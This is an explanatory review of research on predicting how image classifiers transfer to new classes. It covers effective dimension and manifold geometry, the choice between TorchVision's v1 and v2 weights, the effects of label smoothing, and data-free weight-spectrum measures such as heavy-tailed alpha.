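| Entropy of the outputs | −0.75 | −0.35 | 0.85 |

Effective dimension and effective utility correlated with accuracy on new classes in all 16 sets, and always in the same direction: the lower they were, the worse the network did. Even so, the strength varied a lot. A correlation of 0.95 accounts for about 90% of the variation between networks, and one of 0.62 for only about 38%. The weakest result for effective dimension came from VGG-13, where both numerical rank (0.89) and sparsity (0.83) did better. (Despite its name, the sparsity formula counts activations that are not zero, so a high score means many active units.)

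The participation ratio, a simpler measure that does not rely on a theory of classification, was nearly as good as effective dimension in most sets. It failed in two sets, both with AdamW, where it reached only 0.24 for VGG-19 and 0.20 for EfficientNet-B0, compared with 0.79 and 0.70 for effective dimension. The advantage of effective dimension comes mainly from these two cases.

ID accuracy often carries a lot of information about transfer to new classes, although Chou and colleagues call it weakly predictive. Among the VGG-19 networks trained with SGD, test accuracy had a correlation of −0.96 with accuracy on CIFAR-100, marginally stronger than the 0.94 for effective dimension. Networks that did better on the ten original classes reliably did worse on the new ones. With AdamW, test accuracy's correlation with CIFAR-100 accuracy was 0.41 for VGG-19 and 0.76 for ResNet-18. A reader can therefore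 use ID accuracy to predict transfer only if they already know the sign of the correlation for the particular architecture and optimizer, and the same limitation applies to entropy.

The correlations were about as strong when the researchers computed the geometric markers on training pictures instead of held-out ones. One sentence on their poster associates failure with larger effective dimension and utility, but this must be a mistake, since the correlations on the same poster show the opposite.

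Effective dimension's record is unlikely to be due to chance, even though it was one of 18 candidate markers, because the correlation was positive and statistically significant in every set. A more serious concern is that the networks in each set differ mainly in learning rate and weight decay. These settings could compress the object manifolds and also damage the features in some other way, in which case effective dimension would only be a proxy for the settings. Neither setting was among the 18 markers, so the results don't show whether weight decay alone would have predicted just as well. The three seeds for each combination of settings also aren't fully independent, so the 48 networks provide somewhat less evidence than 48 independent observations would.

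### Why easier separation can go with worse transfer

According to the formula for $N_{\text{crit}}$, lower effective dimension makes the classes a network was trained on easier to separate. This is consistent with the main result, that lower effective dimension predicts worse performance, because that prediction is about other classes.

For the original task, compression is an advantage. *Separability and geometry of object manifolds in deep neural networks* uses a related measure called manifold capacity, the largest number of classes per neuron that a linear classifier can separate. With many classes and neurons, capacity is highest, at 2, when each class is a single point. Brains seem to compress too. Chou, Kim and colleagues analyzed recordings from a mouse learning to judge whether a series of signals was fast or slow. Over 22 sessions, effective dimension fell as the mouse's accuracy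 rose (correlation −0.91).

But a network compresses a class by discarding differences between its members, and a later task may depend on those differences. Color hardly helps a network tell cats from airplanes, so the network can map gray and orange cats to the same point, which removes one direction of variation from the cat representations. Color would help a probe that later has to distinguish apples from pears, but the frozen features no longer contain it.

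Chou and colleagues call this overspecialization. In their view, low effective dimension means the network uses few features, and low utility means it has compressed the variation within classes inefficiently. They connect overspecialization to shortcut learning, as when a classifier recognizes cows by the grass around them.

The first half of this account fits the data better than the second. A probe on new classes tests fairly directly whether features have lost useful information, but it doesn't test for shortcuts, which make a classifier fail on classes it was trained on. A network that recognizes cows by the grass around them might even have a high-dimensional cloud of cow representations, because meadows vary a great deal. Chou and colleagues did not plant a known shortcut in the training data to see whether effective dimension fell, and they leave a rigorous link between shortcuts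 and compression to future work.

The researchers acknowledge that untrained networks, whose weights are still random, have very high effective dimension but generalize poorly. These networks' features vary in many directions because they have not adapted to any task. High effective dimension is therefore a good sign only among networks that have learned the original task about equally well.

In an earlier experiment, reported in *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy*, Chou, Le and colleagues (2025) trained networks on CIFAR-10 and varied how much the internal features changed during training. In lazy learning, the features stay close to their random starting values, and most of the adaptation happens in the final classifier. In rich learning, the features change to suit the task. Probe accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose as the networks moved from lazy to rich learning, then dropped sharply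 when learning became what the researchers call ultra-rich. Test accuracy on CIFAR-10 kept improving throughout, so it would not have revealed the drop.

### Corrupted pictures

The forecasts failed on another kind of OOD data, the corrupted pictures of the original ten classes in CIFAR-10C. Chou and colleagues needed no probe for this test because the original classifier can label these pictures directly. ID test accuracy was the strongest predictor, although not in every case. The link between compression and failure did not hold, and the geometric patterns varied with the kind of corruption.

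This makes sense if compression works by discarding information. A network that ignores most differences between cats still has what it needs to recognize one, and it might even recognize blurred cats better if blur is among the differences it ignores. In the experiment by Chou, Le and colleagues, accuracy on CIFAR-10C likewise kept improving in the ultra-rich networks, even though their features had become much worse for CIFAR-100.

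In the experiment by D'Amour and colleagues, ID accuracy was a poor guide to performance on pixelated photographs because the copies of ResNet-50 had almost the same ID accuracy. It was far more informative for the CIFAR-10 networks, which differed in their training settings and covered a range of seven points in ID accuracy.

A user therefore has to know which kind of shift to expect before choosing a marker. The ordinary test score is the better guide if a camera will get dirty but keep photographing the same ten kinds of object, while effective dimension is better if the features will be reused for other objects. These experiments don't identify a single marker for a network that will face both shifts.

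### Other evidence on compression

Earlier studies disagree about whether compression helps or hurts performance, partly because they tested on different data. Chou and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Ansuini and others, which found that networks with low-dimensional final layers tend to have higher test accuracy. That result is for in-distribution data, where it agrees with the formula for $N_{\text{crit}}$.

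*Emergent Riemannian geometry over learning discrete computations on continuous manifolds* (2025) is a harder case, because its test data were missing from training. The researchers trained small networks on XOR, a simple logical task in which the correct output is "yes" if exactly one of two inputs is "yes", and left out one region of the possible inputs. Networks with low-dimensional, rich features gave correct answers in that region, and networks with high-dimensional, lazy features did not. But the same rule applied inside and outside the region, so the networks needed to ignore irrelevant variation. The comparison is also between rich and lazy learning, where even Chou and colleagues expect high dimension to be a bad sign.

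The closest support comes from *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?* (2020), which compared training objectives for networks on ImageNet. Several objectives gave higher ImageNet accuracy than the standard one and separated the ImageNet classes more strongly, but their features worked substantially worse on new tasks when kept frozen. When researchers retrained the whole network on the new task, the choice of objective made little difference. This suggests that overspecialization matters mostly when features are reused without retraining, because further training can recover much of what the network discarded.

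The number of training classes may matter as well. Chou and colleagues cite a 2022 paper by Galanti and others, which showed that collapsed features can still work for new classes if the network was trained on enough classes with enough examples. This is because a network that has to distinguish a thousand kinds of object can't discard color or texture, even if it represents each kind as a point. CIFAR-10 has only ten classes, so compression may do unusual damage in networks trained on it.

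### A theory with four geometric properties

There is also a mathematical argument for why dimension should help. Wakhloo, Slatton and Chung (2026), in *Neural population geometry and optimal coding of tasks with shared latent structure*, derived a formula for how well a simple classifier will do on a family of related tasks. Chung is also an author of the CIFAR-10 paper, so the theory comes from the same line of research. It assumes that every stimulus varies in a few underlying ways, such as the shape, size and position of an object, and that each task divides the stimuli according to some mixture of these variables. The classifier learns from $p$ examples by comparing the average activity for the two answers. Its expected error rate is

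$$E_g = \frac{1}{\pi}\tan^{-1}\!\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2pc^2\,\text{PR}} + \frac{1}{f} + \frac{1}{s} - 1}.$$

PR is the participation ratio of the activity across all stimuli. The term $c$ measures how strongly the activity correlates with the underlying variables. The term $f$ is high if the network represents different variables, such as shape and size, along separate directions, and $s$ is high if irrelevant noise lies outside those directions. Raising any of the four lowers the error if the others stay the same.

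Dimension appears only in the first fraction, which shrinks as the number of examples grows. Suppose $c^2\,\text{PR}$ is 0.1 and the remaining terms, $1/f + 1/s - 1$, sum to 0.2. With 100 examples, doubling the participation ratio cuts the expected error from 17.1% to 15.5%. With 10,000 examples, the error is about 13.4% with or without the doubling.

The condition that the other properties stay the same matters because in practice they often don't. In the trained networks that Wakhloo and colleagues examined, layers that raised the dimension tended to lower the correlation $c$. John (2026) explains in *How the Brain and AI Reuse Old Knowledge in New Situations* that a compressed representation, which keeps only the most informative features, is better when examples are scarce, and an expanded one is better when they are plentiful. This is compatible with the calculation above, in which extra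 dimension helped most with few examples, because that calculation holds the other three properties fixed, whereas the best representation for scarce data gives up dimension in exchange for a higher correlation with the variables that matter most.

For a network that locates a mouse's body parts in photographs, the formula's predictions were slightly biased but accounted for nearly all the variation in error from layer to layer ($R^2 = 0.988$). The formula also predicted how well a classifier could read object properties from recordings of monkeys' visual areas. Valeria Fascianelli, a neuroscientist who was not involved, told The Transmitter (*Error equation predicts brain’s ability to generalize*) that it is unclear whether the formula applies to more complex tasks. She said dimension may instead shrink over time when an animal has to find a hidden rule among many visual features.

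The theory makes the CIFAR-10 result more plausible but does not fully explain it. The theory's participation ratio covers all the stimuli together, whereas effective dimension describes the variation within each training class. The theory's tasks also share underlying variables, whereas the differences between cats and dogs may not be the ones that matter for apples and castles. Researchers could test how far the theory and the result agree by training the CIFAR-100 probes on different numbers of images, measuring all four properties each time, and checking whether dimension still predicts accuracy after controlling for the other three.

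## Choosing between two versions of an ImageNet model

For the last step of their method, Chou and colleagues moved from their own CIFAR-10 networks to published ones. TorchVision, PyTorch's image library, offers pretrained networks in many architectures, some with two sets of weights, an older one (v1) and a newer one (v2). The v2 weights score higher on ImageNet, so an engineer who wants to reuse the features on other images would normally pick them. Chou and colleagues tested whether effective dimension and effective utility, measured only on ImageNet images, are a better basis for this choice than the ImageNet score.

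They compared the two versions of each of 20 architectures. For each version, they drew two ImageNet classes at random, with 50 pictures from each, computed both markers, and repeated this 100 times. Their rule is to choose the version with both the higher effective dimension and the higher utility, but only if each gap exceeds the sum of the two versions' standard errors. For example, if the effective dimensions are 10.0 and 9.5, with standard errors of 0.2 each, the gap of 0.5 exceeds 0.4 and counts. If the standard errors are 0.3 each, their sum is 0.6, so the gap doesn't count and the rule selects neither version. The standard errors account for variation in which pictures were drawn, but not for variation between training runs, because each version comes from a single run.

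To check the verdicts, the researchers froze each network and trained linear probes on nine other collections of pictures. These are the results for RegNet_X 1.6GF, a fairly small convolutional network:

| | Older weights (v1) | Newer weights (v2) | Advantage of v1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective dimension | 11.35 | 9.19 | 2.16 |
| Effective utility | 0.935 | 0.908 | 0.027 |
| ImageNet accuracy (%) | 77.04 | 79.67 | −2.63 |
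| Aircraft models | 40.37 | 22.99 | 17.38 |
| Car models | 53.96 | 40.46 | 13.50 |
| Flowers | 88.28 | 79.22 | 9.06 |
| Plant, animal and fungus species | 39.33 | 32.68 | 6.65 |
| Food dishes | 72.36 | 68.03 | 4.33 |
| Textures | 68.60 | 67.06 | 1.54 |
| Skin lesions | 79.45 | 78.26 | 1.19 |
| Scenes | 44.27 | 43.48 | 0.79 |
| Pet breeds | 91.89 | 92.43 | −0.54 |

The older weights score better on both markers, and they did better on eight of the nine collections. Someone who chose the newer weights for their ImageNet accuracy would have gained 2.6 points on ImageNet but lost 17 points on aircraft.

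### The headline figures and a missing baseline

Chou and colleagues report that the markers were right in 73.02% of comparisons, against 37.22% for ImageNet accuracy. The first figure is 92 out of 126 comparisons (14 architectures times nine collections). Their results table lists 14 architectures, but their text mentions 15 models, which would make 135 comparisons. The second figure can't come from the same 126 comparisons, because no whole number out of 126 gives 37.22%. It matches 67 out of 180 (all 20 architectures times nine collections). The two percentages therefore seem to describe different sets of networks.

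In the 126 comparisons where the markers made a prediction, choosing the version with higher ImageNet accuracy was right only 40 times (32%), which makes the markers look even better. But doing the opposite, which here means always choosing the older weights, was right 85 times (67%) and requires no measurements.

| Architectures | Comparisons | Markers right | "Always v1" right | ImageNet accuracy right |
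|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight RegNets | 72 | 58 | 58 | 14 |
| MobileNetV3 and ResNet-152 | 18 | 14 | 14 | 4 |
| Three vision transformers | 27 | 12 | 12 | 14 |
| Wide ResNet-50-2 | 9 | 8 | 1 | 8 |
| Total | 126 | 92 | 85 | 40 |

(One comparison was a tie, so the last two columns add up to 125.)

The markers' lead of seven comparisons over the simpler rule comes entirely from Wide ResNet-50-2. For the other 13 architectures, the markers always pointed to the older weights, so both rules picked the same version. A coin toss would have had an even chance of picking the better version of Wide ResNet-50-2, so the lead is only weak evidence that the markers work better than the simpler rule.

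The 126 comparisons are also far from independent. Eight of the 14 architectures are RegNets, a family of closely related designs, and the nine results for each architecture depend on the same two sets of weights. (One of the eight may carry the wrong name. The ImageNet accuracies for "RegNet_Y 8GF" are those that PyTorch's *Introducing TorchVision New Multi-Weight Support API* lists for RegNet_X 8GF.)

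Two things count in the markers' favor. Chou and colleagues chose them beforehand on CIFAR-10, whereas the rule "always v1" could be read off the transfer results afterwards. The marker-based rule also seems to have made no choice in the right cases. If 37.22% is indeed 67 out of 180, the newer weights won about 27 of 54 comparisons among the six architectures missing from the table, so neither version was generally better for them.

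Chou and colleagues also tried markers other than effective dimension and utility, including the participation ratio, numerical rank and neural collapse, alone and in pairs. Accuracy ranged from 62% to 76%, and some alternatives did slightly better than the chosen pair. They say they were looking only for an improvement on ImageNet accuracy, not for the single best marker. "Always v1" falls in the middle of that range, though the figures aren't strictly comparable because the architectures left without a prediction can differ from marker to marker.

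### Pets and vision transformers

The markers' success varied a lot between collections. They were right for all 14 architectures on food and 13 on flowers, but only seven on scenes and four on pet breeds.

The newer weights probably did well on the pets because most of the breeds are ImageNet classes, and compression should help on classes the network was trained on. In *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, Kornblith and colleagues found that ImageNet includes 25 of the 37 cat and dog breeds in this collection. An ImageNet network can identify 71.2% of the pets without further training if its labels are matched to the breeds. The pet breeds therefore shouldn't really count as new classes. Without them, the markers are right in 88 of 112 comparisons (79%) and "always v1" in 82 (73%).

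The markers' errors are harder to explain away for the three vision transformers, which cut a picture into patches and use attention to combine them. The markers favored v1 for all three, and were right on seven of nine collections for the smallest (ViT-B/16), four for the middle one (ViT-L/16) and one for the largest (ViT-H/14). In ViT-L/16, effective dimension fell from 9.56 to 6.49 between v1 and v2, the biggest drop in the table, yet accuracy rose from 45.5% to 55.8% on aircraft and from 58.4% to 66.2% on wild species.

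For these networks, "v1" and "v2" differ in how much of the network was trained on ImageNet, not in the age of the recipe. According to PyTorch's documentation page *vit_h_14*, both start from the same network, pre-trained by a method called SWAG. One version keeps the SWAG layers frozen and trains only a linear classifier on top to recognize the ImageNet classes. The other trains all the layers further on ImageNet. SWAG uses pictures labeled with hashtags, so ImageNet is only loosely in-distribution for the frozen version. The release notes, *TorchVision 0.13, including new Multi-weights API, new pre-trained weights, and more*, call the frozen weights "great for transfer learning", but for ViT-H/14 the further-trained weights did better on seven collections and tied on one.

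There may also be a technical problem. Chou and colleagues report resizing all images to 224 pixels, while PyTorch lists 518 pixels as the minimum for the further-trained ViT-H/14. But that version won most of its comparisons anyway, so a handicap from small images wouldn't explain why the markers favored the other version. The simplest reading is that extra training on ImageNet both compressed the classes, which lowered effective dimension, and taught these large networks something useful, which effective dimension doesn't measure.

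### What changed between the versions

Most of the other architectures did get a new recipe. PyTorch developed it on ResNet-50 and describes it in *How to Train State-Of-The-Art Models Using TorchVision’s Latest Primitives* (2021). The new recipe trains for 600 passes through the data instead of 90, distorts pictures more heavily, blends pairs of pictures and their labels, uses smaller training crops, averages the weights during training, and lowers weight decay. It raised ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy from 76.1% to 80.9%. Because so many things changed at once, comparing v1 and v2 can't show which changes hurt transfer.

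One ingredient is an obvious suspect. Label smoothing changes the answer that a network learns to give. Ordinarily the target is 1 for the correct class and 0 for every other. With a smoothing strength $\alpha$ and $K$ classes, the target for class $k$ becomes

$$s_k = (1-\alpha)\,y_k + \frac{\alpha}{K},$$

where $y_k$ is the original 1 or 0. The new recipe uses $\alpha = 0.1$, so with ImageNet's 1,000 classes the correct class gets 0.9001 and each of the others gets 0.0001. This discourages overconfidence. In PyTorch's step-by-step account it added only 0.3 points to ImageNet accuracy, though PyTorch warns that the account is an idealized one.

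Kornblith and colleagues had already measured what label smoothing does to transfer. They trained eight copies of ResNet-50 with each of nine training objectives and measured how well each objective separated the classes:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\bar{d}_{\text{within}}}{\bar{d}_{\text{total}}}.$$

Here $\bar{d}_{\text{within}}$ is the average distance between feature vectors of the same class, measured by angle, and $\bar{d}_{\text{total}}$ is the average over all classes. If the two averages are 0.6 and 1.0, $R^2$ is 0.4. Label smoothing raised $R^2$ from 0.349 to 0.420 and ImageNet accuracy from 77.0% to 77.6%. But probe accuracy fell from 60.3% to 54.8% on car models and from 74.6% to 72.7% on food, while rising from 92.0% to 92.9% on pets. This experiment changed only the training objective, and the pattern is much the same as in the RegNets.

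They also varied the strength of the effect by changing the temperature, a setting in one of their objectives that controls how tightly the classes bunch up. As they raised it from 0.04 to 0.08, ImageNet accuracy stayed at about 77.6%, while $R^2$ climbed from 0.562 to 0.770 and accuracy on cars dropped from 45.1% to 25.7%. Measuring compression would have given warning of the drop on cars, which ImageNet accuracy did not show.

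Before Chou and colleagues ran their test, Iofinova, Peste and colleagues had already acted on the problem in *How Well Do Sparse ImageNet Models Transfer?* (2021), a study of networks with most of their weights removed. For two of the methods they compared, the available networks had been trained with label smoothing. They retrained these networks without it, and the new versions transferred better, particularly when only the final layer was trained on the new task. An engineer could therefore have predicted much of the v1/v2 result by checking whether the newer recipe used label smoothing. Chou and colleagues list label smoothing among the changes that may explain v2's higher ImageNet accuracy, but they don't separate its effect on transfer from the effects of the other changes.

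### Cause, intermediate step or by-product

The new recipe raises the same doubt as the training settings of the CIFAR-10 networks. If it hurts transfer by compressing the classes, effective dimension measures a step in how the recipe causes the failure. Otherwise, the lower effective dimension is only a by-product of the recipe, and raising it would not improve transfer.

In theory, label smoothing should discard information. *Label Smoothing is a Pragmatic Information Bottleneck* (Kudo, 2025) showed that label smoothing leads to outputs that keep as much information about the label as possible for a given amount of information about the picture, if the network is flexible enough and no input has two conflicting labels. Such a network drops details like those that distinguish one cat from another. However, the proof is about the network's outputs, not the feature vectors one layer earlier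 that a probe uses.

Kudo's experiments also cast doubt on the link that Chou and colleagues draw between compression and shortcuts. Label smoothing made networks less sensitive to redundant cues, which add no information about the label beyond what the informative cues provide. For example, the background behind a cow is redundant if the animal's shape already determines the label.

An experiment from 2025 comes closer to testing whether compression does the damage. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MaxSup*, showed that label smoothing adds this penalty to the usual training objective:

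$$L_{\text{LS}} = \alpha\left(z_{\text{gt}} - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} z_k\right),$$

where $z_{\text{gt}}$ is the network's raw score for the correct class and the sum runs over its scores for all classes. When the network is right, the penalty reins in its confidence. When the network is wrong, the penalty still pushes down the score of the correct class, which makes the error worse. MaxSup replaces $z_{\text{gt}}$ with the highest score, whichever class it belongs to, so that a wrong answer gets pushed down instead.

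Zhou and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet with each method, then used linear probes to test the frozen features on CIFAR-10. The "spread" in the table is the average within-class distance on ImageNet validation images.

| Method | ImageNet accuracy | Spread | $R^2$ | Probe accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 76.4% | 0.331 | 0.445 | 81.4% |
| Label smoothing | 76.9% | 0.254 | 0.461 | 74.6% |
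| MaxSup | 77.7% | 0.300 | 0.497 | 81.0% |
| Logit penalty | 76.7% | 0.314 | 0.602 | 72.4% |

MaxSup improved ImageNet accuracy more than label smoothing did, while keeping more of the spread and nearly all of the transfer accuracy. That fits the view that compression is one of the steps by which label smoothing lowers transfer accuracy. It also shows that ImageNet accuracy can improve with little loss in transfer accuracy.

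The logit penalty in the last row, which shrinks all the raw scores together, doesn't fit the pattern as well, because it left more spread than MaxSup but gave the worst transfer of the four methods. Class separation doesn't rank the methods correctly either, since MaxSup has a higher $R^2$ than label smoothing and transfers much better. Something besides these two quantities must matter, possibly effective dimension, which Zhou and colleagues didn't measure. The size of the harm also depends on the set-up. Label smoothing reduced transfer to CIFAR-10 by 6.8 points here but by only 0.8 points in the experiment by Kornblith and colleagues.

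In the v1/v2 results, the new recipe evidently doesn't always lower both markers, which is some evidence that the markers reflect more than the recipe. Wide ResNet-50-2 got the new recipe, according to the TorchVision 0.13 release notes, but its effective dimension rose from 9.19 to 10.59 and it transferred better. ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 also got the new recipe, and both were among the 20 architectures but not among the 14 with a verdict.

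The size of the drop in effective dimension also correlates with the average loss of accuracy over the nine collections, at about $r = 0.74$ across the eight RegNets. Most of this correlation comes from a difference between small and large networks. In the four smaller RegNets, effective dimension fell by 1.8 to 2.5 and accuracy by 5 to 6.4 points. In the four larger ones, effective dimension fell by 0.6 to 1.7 and accuracy by about 3 points. Among the larger four, the network whose dimension fell least lost as much accuracy as the others. The new recipe may reduce accuracy more in small networks for reasons unrelated to dimension.

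An experiment using fairly little compute could settle much of this. Researchers would train one architecture many times, with and without label smoothing, keeping everything else the same. If effective dimension still predicted transfer among networks trained with the same recipe, it would add information beyond the recipe. They would then need to leave label smoothing on and raise the dimension directly, for instance by adding a term to the training objective that rewards variation within classes. If transfer recovered in step with the dimension, compression would be part of the cause, but if only the dimension recovered, the marker would be a by-product. Chou and colleagues list causal mechanisms and "geometry-aware regularization" among their open questions.

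### What remains after fine-tuning

The tests so far kept the networks frozen. Engineers often retrain the whole network on the new task instead, and the choice of version then matters much less. Chou and colleagues retrained both versions on the flower and car collections for 50 passes, checking accuracy at 40 points. Both versions reached similar accuracy by the end, though networks that started from the older weights sometimes learned faster at first.

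Kornblith and colleagues got similar results. Networks pre-trained with and without label smoothing differed by 5.5 points on cars with frozen features, but reached 91.2% and 91.3% after full fine-tuning. The researchers found that the gap shrank because the training objectives had produced nearly the same features except in about the last third of the network, which changes a great deal during fine-tuning.

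Fine-tuning the whole network also tends to improve accuracy more than choosing the better version does. Iofinova and colleagues report that an ordinary ResNet-50 reaches 49.2% accuracy on aircraft when only the final layer is retrained and 83.6% when all layers are. That 34-point gain is twice the difference between the two versions of RegNet_X 1.6GF.

The markers are therefore most useful to someone who has to keep the features frozen and doesn't yet know what the new task will be. An engineer who already has labeled pictures from the new task can train a probe on each version and compare them directly. Chou and colleagues tested only image classifiers. They describe extending the approach to language models and other systems as an open challenge, which would have to start with identifying how those systems fail.

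## Judging a network from its weights alone

Computing the geometric markers requires images like those the network was trained on. People who download a published model often don't have such images, so several groups have looked for markers that need only the weights. Most of this work is about predicting ordinary in-distribution (ID) accuracy. Accurate predictions would mainly help people who have no test data, and would provide little information about how a network handles unfamiliar inputs.

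### From a weight matrix to alpha

A layer's weights form a matrix $W$ with $N$ rows and $M$ columns, where $N$ is at least as large as $M$. The first step is to compute the layer's correlation matrix,

$$X = \frac{1}{N} W^{\top} W,$$

and its $M$ eigenvalues. Each eigenvalue measures how strongly the layer amplifies one pattern of activity. Together they make up the layer's spectrum.

The second step compares the spectrum with what random matrix theory expects. If the weights were independent random numbers with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, nearly all the eigenvalues of a large matrix would fall between two edges:

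$$\lambda_{\pm} = \sigma^2\left(1 \pm \sqrt{M/N}\right)^2.$$

For a matrix with 1,000 rows, 250 columns and a variance of 1, the edges are 0.25 and 2.25. Layers start out random, so an eigenvalue of 6 in this matrix after training almost certainly came from training.

In many trained layers the large eigenvalues trail off gradually, with no clear edge. The last step is to fit a power law to this tail, $\rho(\lambda) \propto \lambda^{-\alpha}$, where $\rho(\lambda)$ is the density of eigenvalues near $\lambda$. Each doubling of $\lambda$ divides the density by $2^{\alpha}$, which is 4 if $\alpha$ is 2 and 64 if $\alpha$ is 6. A low $\alpha$ therefore means a heavy tail, with a few patterns much stronger than the rest.

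Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney's theory of these tails, heavy-tailed self-regularization, treats a heavy tail as a sign that the layer has learned correlations at many scales, so a lower alpha should mean a better model. However, an alpha below 2 is supposed to indicate overfitting, and a high alpha indicates an undertrained layer that is still close to random. The upper limit of the healthy range isn't settled. *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (Preen and Smith, 2026) gives the range as 2 to 4, while *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist, 2026) gives it as 2 to 6.

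### Results on public models

Martin, Peng and Mahoney (2020), in *Predicting trends in the quality of state-of-the-art neural networks*, examined hundreds of public models without using any data. They found the average alpha helpful for telling badly trained models from good ones, but less so for ranking the good ones. For ranking they used a weighted alpha,

$$\hat{\alpha} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} \alpha_l \log \lambda_{\max,l},$$

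where $L$ is the number of weight matrices and $\lambda_{\max,l}$ is the largest eigenvalue of matrix $l$.

They compared weighted alpha with published ImageNet results using a rank correlation, which is 1 if two orderings match, −1 if one reverses the other and 0 if they are unrelated. The absolute correlation was 0.93 for six VGG networks, 1.0 for five ResNets and 1.0 for four DenseNets. But the average of $\log \lambda_{\max}$, which omits alpha, gave the same three values. Alpha made a difference only in a larger set of 19 ResNets, where it raised the correlation from 0.79 to 0.89. The networks in each series also differ mostly in depth, so any quantity that changes steadily with depth would rank them well.

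Another weakness of weighted alpha is that $\lambda_{\max}$ depends on the scale of the weights. In a simple two-layer ReLU network, multiplying the first layer's weights by 10 and dividing the second layer's by 10 leaves every output unchanged, but it raises the first $\lambda_{\max}$ by a factor of 100 and lowers the second by the same factor. If the two layers' alphas are 2 and 4, weighted alpha drops by 2 (using base-10 logarithms). Such rescaling does not change alpha itself.

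### Good averages can hide complete failures

Two large controlled experiments tested other proposed measures. Neither covered alpha, but both show what a fair test requires. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) trained more than 10,000 image classifiers and computed over 40 measures for them to predict the generalization gap, the difference between accuracy on the training data and on new ID data. In the main experiment they varied seven settings, such as depth, learning rate and dropout (randomly switching off activations during training). Each setting had three values, which gives $3^7 = 2{,}187$ combinations.

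A rank correlation across all the networks can mislead, because a measure that detected only depth, and guessed otherwise, would still score 0.362. Jiang and colleagues therefore also compared networks that differed in only one setting and averaged the results over the seven settings. The depth-only measure would score 0.11 by this method.

Some well-known measures did worse than guessing. A theoretical bound based on the largest singular value of each layer had a correlation of −0.537, so networks with higher complexity by this measure tended to have smaller generalization gaps. The best measures were of sharpness, or how easily small changes to the weights raise the training error. One reached 0.484 overall and 0.516 on the stricter average. But even an average over settings can hide a failure. Another sharpness measure averaged 0.398, but scored 0.716 when the learning rate varied and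 −0.359 when dropout varied.

For this reason, Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, judged each measure by its worst case. They took pairs of settings that differed in one respect, such as a depth of two layers or three, trained ten networks with each, and checked whether the measure predicted which would have the larger generalization gap. They tested 24 measures this way, with about 1.6 million comparisons. Every measure was wrong every time on at least one pair of settings. One of the better measures did well when depth went from three layers to four but failed completely from four to five.

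### Alpha as a detector of bad labels

In *Spectral Signatures of Data Quality*, Loftus (2026) tested alpha itself in two controlled experiments on small networks that classify handwritten digits. In the first, he replaced a share of the training labels with random ones, in 21 steps from none to all, and trained three networks at each step. He then predicted the test accuracy at each step from a line fitted to the other 20. The table gives the resulting $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than the average. In the second, he kept all the labels correct and varied width, depth, learning rate and weight decay in 180 combinations.

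| Measure | $R^2$, varying label noise | $R^2$, varying training settings |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha of one middle layer | 0.984 | 0.167 |
| Effective rank of the same layer | 0.750 | 0.094 |
| Overall size of the weights | 0.044 | 0.219 |

Alpha predicted accuracy almost perfectly when the labels varied, but only weakly when the training settings varied. Loftus's explanation is that a network can represent ten real classes with a few strong patterns, whereas memorizing random labels takes many separate adjustments. In the first layer, 6.4% of the eigenvalues lay above the random band after training on correct labels, compared with 76% after training on random ones.

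Jiang and colleagues had warned against experiments that vary the share of random labels, because the resulting networks aren't typical, so Loftus presents alpha as a test of data quality and not as a general predictor. He calibrated a detector on artificial label noise and applied it to CIFAR-10 networks trained on labels containing real human mistakes. Its estimate of the share of wrong labels was off by 3 percentage points when about 9% were wrong, and by 9 points when about 40% were. The detector requires first training similar networks at several known noise levels, so it isn't really data-free.

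The experiment also shows why a "healthy" range is risky. The first layer of the network trained on random labels had an alpha of 3.5, well inside the range of 2 to 6, yet the network's test accuracy was 9.9%, no better than guessing. (Loftus fits the tail differently from Martin and colleagues, so the comparison is approximate.)

Weight spectra may reveal other effects of memorization. Preen and Smith studied attacks meant to determine whether a particular record was in the training data. The attacks succeeded more often on networks with a high stable rank, which is the sum of a layer's eigenvalues divided by the largest. Stable rank predicted the attacks' success better than the generalization gap did.

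### A statistical explanation

Wilson, Hodgkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality*, offer a reason why the spectrum should carry information about quality. They treat a network as a set of features followed by a linear last layer, and ask how probable the training answers are given those features, averaged over all possible last layers. Better features make the answers more probable and so lower the free energy, which is the negative logarithm of this probability.

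Computing it normally requires the training data. But if the last layer fits the training answers exactly, with the smallest weights that can do so, its weights contain enough information to compare networks trained on the same data. With the best choice of one free parameter, the score is

$$\mathcal{F} = \text{constant} + \frac{1}{2}\log\frac{\text{arithmetic mean of the eigenvalues}}{\text{geometric mean of the eigenvalues}}.$$

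For eigenvalues of 1, 1 and 4, the arithmetic mean is 2 and the geometric mean is about 1.59, so the second term is about 0.12. The term is zero when all three eigenvalues are 2.

A more even spectrum therefore gets a better score, which seems to be the opposite of rewarding a heavy tail. Wilson and colleagues respond that a network can't fit complicated data with a spectrum like that of random weights. Under their theory, the best network among those that fit the data is the one whose spectrum is closest to random. This is a reason to examine the shape of the spectrum, but it does not support the rule that a heavier tail is better.

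They compared their score with the older ones on ImageNet networks. A negative rank correlation in the table means networks with lower scores were more accurate, as both theories predict.

| Networks | Weighted alpha | Alpha | Last-layer free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older ResNets | −1.00 | −0.70 | −0.90 |
| Current ResNets | −0.20 | 0.40 | −1.00 |
| All current convolutional networks without dropout | 0.53 | 0.58 | −0.71 |
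| Current networks with dropout before the last layer | −0.45 | −0.08 | 0.00 |
| Vision transformers | 0.07 | 0.77 | 0.14 |

Weighted alpha perfectly ranked the ResNets trained with older recipes, but it was nearly useless for those trained with current ones. Across all current convolutional networks without dropout, its correlation had the wrong sign. Wilson and colleagues suggest that heavy tuning for accuracy has over-regularized the newer weights.

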